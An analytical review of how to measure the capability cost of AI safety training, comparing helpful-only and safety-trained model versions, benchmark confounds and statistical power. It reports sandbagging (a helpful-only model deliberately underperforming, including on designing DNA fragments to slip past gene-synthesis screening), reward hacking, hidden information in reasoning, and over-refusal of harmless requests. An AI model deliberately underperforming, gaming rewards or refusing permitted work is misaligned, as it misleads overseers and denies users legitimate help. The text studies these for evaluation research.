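Anthropic's website gives its models a system prompt with safety instructions, which developers using the API can leave out. Anthropic reports that these instructions improved how Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests, and it found the same for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. If a tester uses the website for the released model and the API for a helpful-only one, part of the difference comes from the prompt. A cautious prompt usually makes the capability loss from safety training look larger, but one that the developer has tuned to help the released model with its work can make the loss look smaller.

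To separate the two effects, a tester can run both versions with and without the prompt. With invented scores:

| System prompt | Helpful-only | Safety-trained | Tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| Safety instructions | 80 | 76 | 4 |

In this example, safety training lowers the score by one point, and the safety instructions lower the safety-trained version's score by another three. The instructions don't lower the helpful-only version's score, but that may be because it ignores them. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger found that most helpful-only models ignore an instruction to refuse harmful requests. If this one does too, that accounts for part of the four-point gap.

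Filters outside the model also make safety training appear to reduce capability more than it does. Someone who compared Fable 5 with a helpful-only model on Terminal-Bench would blame training for the 3.7 points lost to filters. Outsiders generally can't switch the filters off, so only the developer can publish scores with and without them for the same weights, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

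### Helpful-only snapshots in safety testing

Developers mostly use helpful-only versions to estimate how much a model could help someone who got past its safeguards. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model kept refusing. The helpful-only version complied but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its automated weapons-related tests, mainly about biology, on several snapshots, including the final model and several helpful-only versions. It reported the highest score any of them got on each test. Some experiments with people took too long to repeat on every snapshot, such as uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without the model's help. Anthropic ran these on an earlier helpful-only snapshot, after its automated tests suggested that the snapshot's dangerous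 abilities were comparable to those of the released model.

Reporting the highest score from several snapshots makes sense if a developer would rather overestimate a danger than miss it, but it can exaggerate the capability lost to safety training. Suppose five snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of three points. The highest score will be about 3.5 points above their true ability on average, by chance. If a tester compared it with a single score from an equally able released model, the released model would appear to be about 3.5 points worse on average.

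Comparison is also hard because tests of both versions concentrate on subjects where the released model is most likely to refuse, so any gap between the versions will mostly reflect refusals. Anthropic's published scores for mathematics, programming and other general abilities normally come from the final model alone. For Mythos 5, the company also ran the tests about known biological weapons on the earlier helpful-only snapshot, but ran the automated tests about designing new ones on the final model, because it didn't refuse them.

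The nearest thing to a general comparison in these documents is a search for tasks on which Opus 4.6 got worse during training. Anthropic examined about 200 tasks that it had run at least five times on two or more snapshots. It looked for cases where even a fairly poor result from an earlier snapshot (the 30th percentile) beat a fairly good result from a later one (the 70th percentile). It found eight:

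| Tasks | Anthropic's explanation for the fall |
| --- | --- |
| 3 weapons-related tasks | Later harmlessness-trained snapshots often refused, while the helpful-only one didn't and scored highly |
| 2 weapons-related tasks | Not fully understood, with very few refusals, but probably harmless variation in behavior |
| 2 AI research tasks | Scores were already near the maximum, and the tasks were prone to reward hacking |
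| 1 cybersecurity task | A quirk that appeared only in short contexts |

The first row is direct evidence that refusals can lower a score without a loss of ability. The small number of cases is some evidence that Opus 4.6 didn't lose much ability during training. But the search could only detect large drops, and it measured the net effect of all the training between snapshots. A two-point loss from harmlessness training would not show up if other training added three points in the same period.

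### Versions that hold back

If the safety-trained model deliberately underperforms, the comparison overstates the capability lost to safety training. It understates the loss if the helpful-only model does so, as the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did in arithmetic.

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5 held back on dangerous-capability tests by having an earlier model, Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine transcripts with suspicious grades. In two, the helpful-only version had decided not to try very hard to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks gene-synthesis companies run on orders. In six others, it considered refusing and then did the task. In the last, the model decided against a trick that would have unfairly improved a program's measured speed.

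Two transcripts in 1,700 would barely change an average. But the check relies on what the model writes down, and after a similar review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that it could miss subtle sandbagging if the model never mentioned it. Training both versions briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks would be a stronger check, because a model that had been holding back should improve much more than one that lacked the ability.

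The transcripts also suggest the helpful-only Mythos 5 hadn't lost its values. In about 1,450 simulated investigations, it behaved much like the ordinary version on measures of misalignment that exclude cooperation with misuse. One of the largest differences was that its actions matched its stated views less often. It would say an AI shouldn't help with some misuse, and then help. If the remaining values affect the model's ability in other areas, they affect both versions, so comparing the two can't reveal the effect.

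### How small a loss can a test detect?

Even with all these problems solved, one test may be too short to show a modest tax. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model gets 75% of them right in one attempt, the standard error of its score is

√( 0.75 × 0.25 / 198 ) ≈ 0.031

or about three points. A two-point tax is four questions, which is less than the ordinary variation in a single score. Comparing two versions makes the uncertainty larger. If we treat their scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points. With a true tax of two points, the measured result could easily be anything from a 6.5-point gain to a 10.5-point loss.

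Both versions answer the same questions, so a tester can estimate the gap between them more precisely by looking only at the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If those make up a tenth of the questions, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, which is still larger than a two-point drop in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need about 2,000 questions with this method and about 7,400 without it.

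Asking each of the 198 questions many times reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but it can't show whether the result would hold for other questions. Averaging over several tests helps more, though it makes a loss confined to one subject harder to see.

Two training runs with the same recipe can produce models of different ability, and testing each model on more questions would only measure that difference more precisely. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a small model's scores can differ by more than ten points between such runs. Most published comparisons use only one training run for each kind of model.

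### Safety scores that measure capability

A study of the tax also needs a measure of safety, to show whether the training had any effect. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests into the single weighted score that varied most between models, called the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with safety scored so that higher meant safer behavior, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

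| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Bias Benchmark, answerable questions | Reading the answer from the passage | 0.77 |
| Bias Benchmark, unanswerable questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
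| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS ranks models much as another capability test would. The researchers use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability while tests of conduct may not, but they warn against assuming this about a new benchmark without measuring it.

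The result matters for claims of a negative tax because training that improves a model's general ability will probably also raise its scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA. Someone could then conclude that better ethics had made the model more capable, when only its general ability had improved. Likewise, Mythos 5 may have scored higher than Opus 4.8 on the answerable half of the Bias Benchmark partly because it is more capable, and not only because it is less evasive.

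The formula used to score a model can matter as much as the choice of test. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways. The Brier score, which averages the squared error of a model's stated probabilities, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20. By the second measure, calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in pretrained ones, which agrees with what OpenAI saw in GPT-4.

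Wang and colleagues found a similar dependence in newer models. R-Judge gives a model records of what an agent did and asks whether each is unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge's usual score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its warnings are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets

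F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With 52.7% of the records unsafe, a model that flags everything would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models. Training a model to maximize this score could produce one that flags everything, much as DirectRefusal produced models that refused harmless requests.

Their study also shows how easily a trade-off can appear by chance. Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven had a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.5 in size.

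AgentHarm's safety score also counts failed attempts at harm as safe, because it is one minus the share of the harmful task that the agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA, got the best AgentHarm score. It may have refused more than the others or been worse at the tasks, and the score doesn't show which. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classifies 24 of 40 agent benchmarks as measuring only safety. Such benchmarks make it hard to identify an agent that is harmless because it gets little done.

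Tests of conduct give less consistent results than tests of moral knowledge. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The newer model behaved better in five families and worse in four. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, also concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. A newer model's better scores on general tests are therefore poor evidence about its conduct, and vice versa.

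A safety score also depends on a judgment about what counts as harm, which is why *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) calls such tests normative. Two developers who disagree about whether political essays are harmful could test the same pair of models and disagree about which one became less useful as it became safer. Reporting separately how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones lets readers apply their own judgment.

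### An experiment that would isolate the values

To find out whether ethical content affects capability, a developer could start from one snapshot that already follows instructions and train three copies with the same amount of computation. Most of the training data would be the developer's standard mix for all three. The copies would differ only in the remaining few percent:

| Copy | Remaining prompts | Rewards on those prompts |
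| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Varied conversations | Useful work, plus ethical conduct |
| Usefulness | The same conversations | Useful work, plus a further useful feature |
| Standard | More of the standard mix | Standard rewards |

Suppose a manager asks for a cheaper delivery schedule in one conversation. The first two copies would both earn points for lowering cost, meeting deadlines and stating assumptions. The values copy would earn another point for keeping the drivers' rest breaks, and the usefulness copy would earn one for something with no ethical content, such as a summary the manager can send to the depots. These extra points should be about equally hard to earn, and the researchers should check that training has moved both copies about equally far from the starting snapshot. Otherwise, a larger loss of capability in one copy could come from overwriting.

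OpenAI's fifteen traits combined ethical traits with professional habits such as checking assumptions. Both versions should be rewarded for the professional habits. The line between ethics and competence will still be arguable in places. For example, telling a manager that nobody has tested a schedule is both honest and useful. Researchers could train more copies that each leave out one trait and see which omission changes the result.

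Researchers would give every copy of the model the same tests, with the same prompts, generous token limits and no outside filters. A grader who doesn't know which copy wrote an answer would label it as a full attempt, a partial answer or a refusal. The researchers would report the refusal rate, the accuracy on questions that all the copies attempted, and the score with refusals marked wrong. The tests should include some tasks where the person or organization the model works for would profit from harming a third party, because math problems can't show whether a copy does worse on such tasks.

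The main comparison is between the values copy and the usefulness copy. If both beat the standard copy by the same amount, the varied conversations caused the gain. If the values copy does worse only when refusals count as errors, it has become more cautious but no less able. If it scores lower on questions that every copy attempted, the ethical content itself has reduced its ability.

Comparing the two versions reliably would take repeated training runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), detecting a two-point difference with 80% power takes about nine runs of each version. Four would be enough for a three-point difference. Training a large model that many times is expensive, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones, because small models lost more ability in the early experiments.

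Anthropic has already run a short experiment with a similar design on a leading model, Opus 4.6, to check whether it hides information in the wording of its reasoning. Anthropic fine-tuned two copies of the pretrained model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts, one with the original reasoning and the other with the same reasoning reworded. The two versions performed very similarly on AIME problems, which suggests that the exact wording carried little hidden information. An experiment on values could also keep the starting model and tasks the same and change one feature of the training data, though it would probably need longer training.

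### How the published comparisons measure up

The table lists the main experiments and the controls each one had for its capability results:

| Study | Same starting model | Reference got equal training | Only the ethical content differs | Refusals separated on capability tests | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bai and colleagues, RLHF against pretrained models | Yes | No | No | No | Small models lost accuracy, large ones kept or gained it |
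| OpenAI, GPT-4 before and after RLHF | Yes | No | No | No | 0.3 points higher on exams |
| Huang and colleagues, refusals added to reasoning models | Yes | No | No | No | Up to 31 points lost |
| Xie and colleagues, refusals in the model's own words | Yes | Only between the two wordings | No | No | Loss of 9 points instead of 39 |
| SAVeR², safety and reasoning together | Yes | No | No | No | Averages within 1.5 points of the original |
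| *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about good AI | Yes | Roughly | Trained, but no capability scores published | No | 2 to 4 points lost |
| OpenAI, documents about good or bad AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No significant difference |
| Khursheed and colleagues, three constitutions | Yes | Only between constitutions | Only the reasons differ | No | Close to the original by the end |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, beneficial traits | Yes | Yes | Trained, but no capability scores published | No | 4.7 points higher on GPQA, 7.1 on SWE-Bench Pro |
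| Ibrahim and colleagues, warm against cold replies | Yes | Yes | Warmth, not ethics | No | 7.4 points more errors in the warm models |
| Zhao and Dong, Jinx | Yes, the finished assistant | No | No | No | Up to 13 points lost in mathematics when refusals were removed |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 against Mythos 5 | Same weights | Yes | No, only filters differ | On Terminal-Bench | At most half a point lost on four of five tests |

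OpenAI's experiment with documents has the best controls, but the company published no scores for it, and later training had removed most of the documents' effect on behavior. The trait experiment changed behavior much more, but OpenAI published no capability scores for the control model it had already trained and didn't report refusals separately on the capability tests.

The column on refusals would be the easiest to fill in, because researchers who kept their models' answers to the capability tests could label the refusals without training new models.
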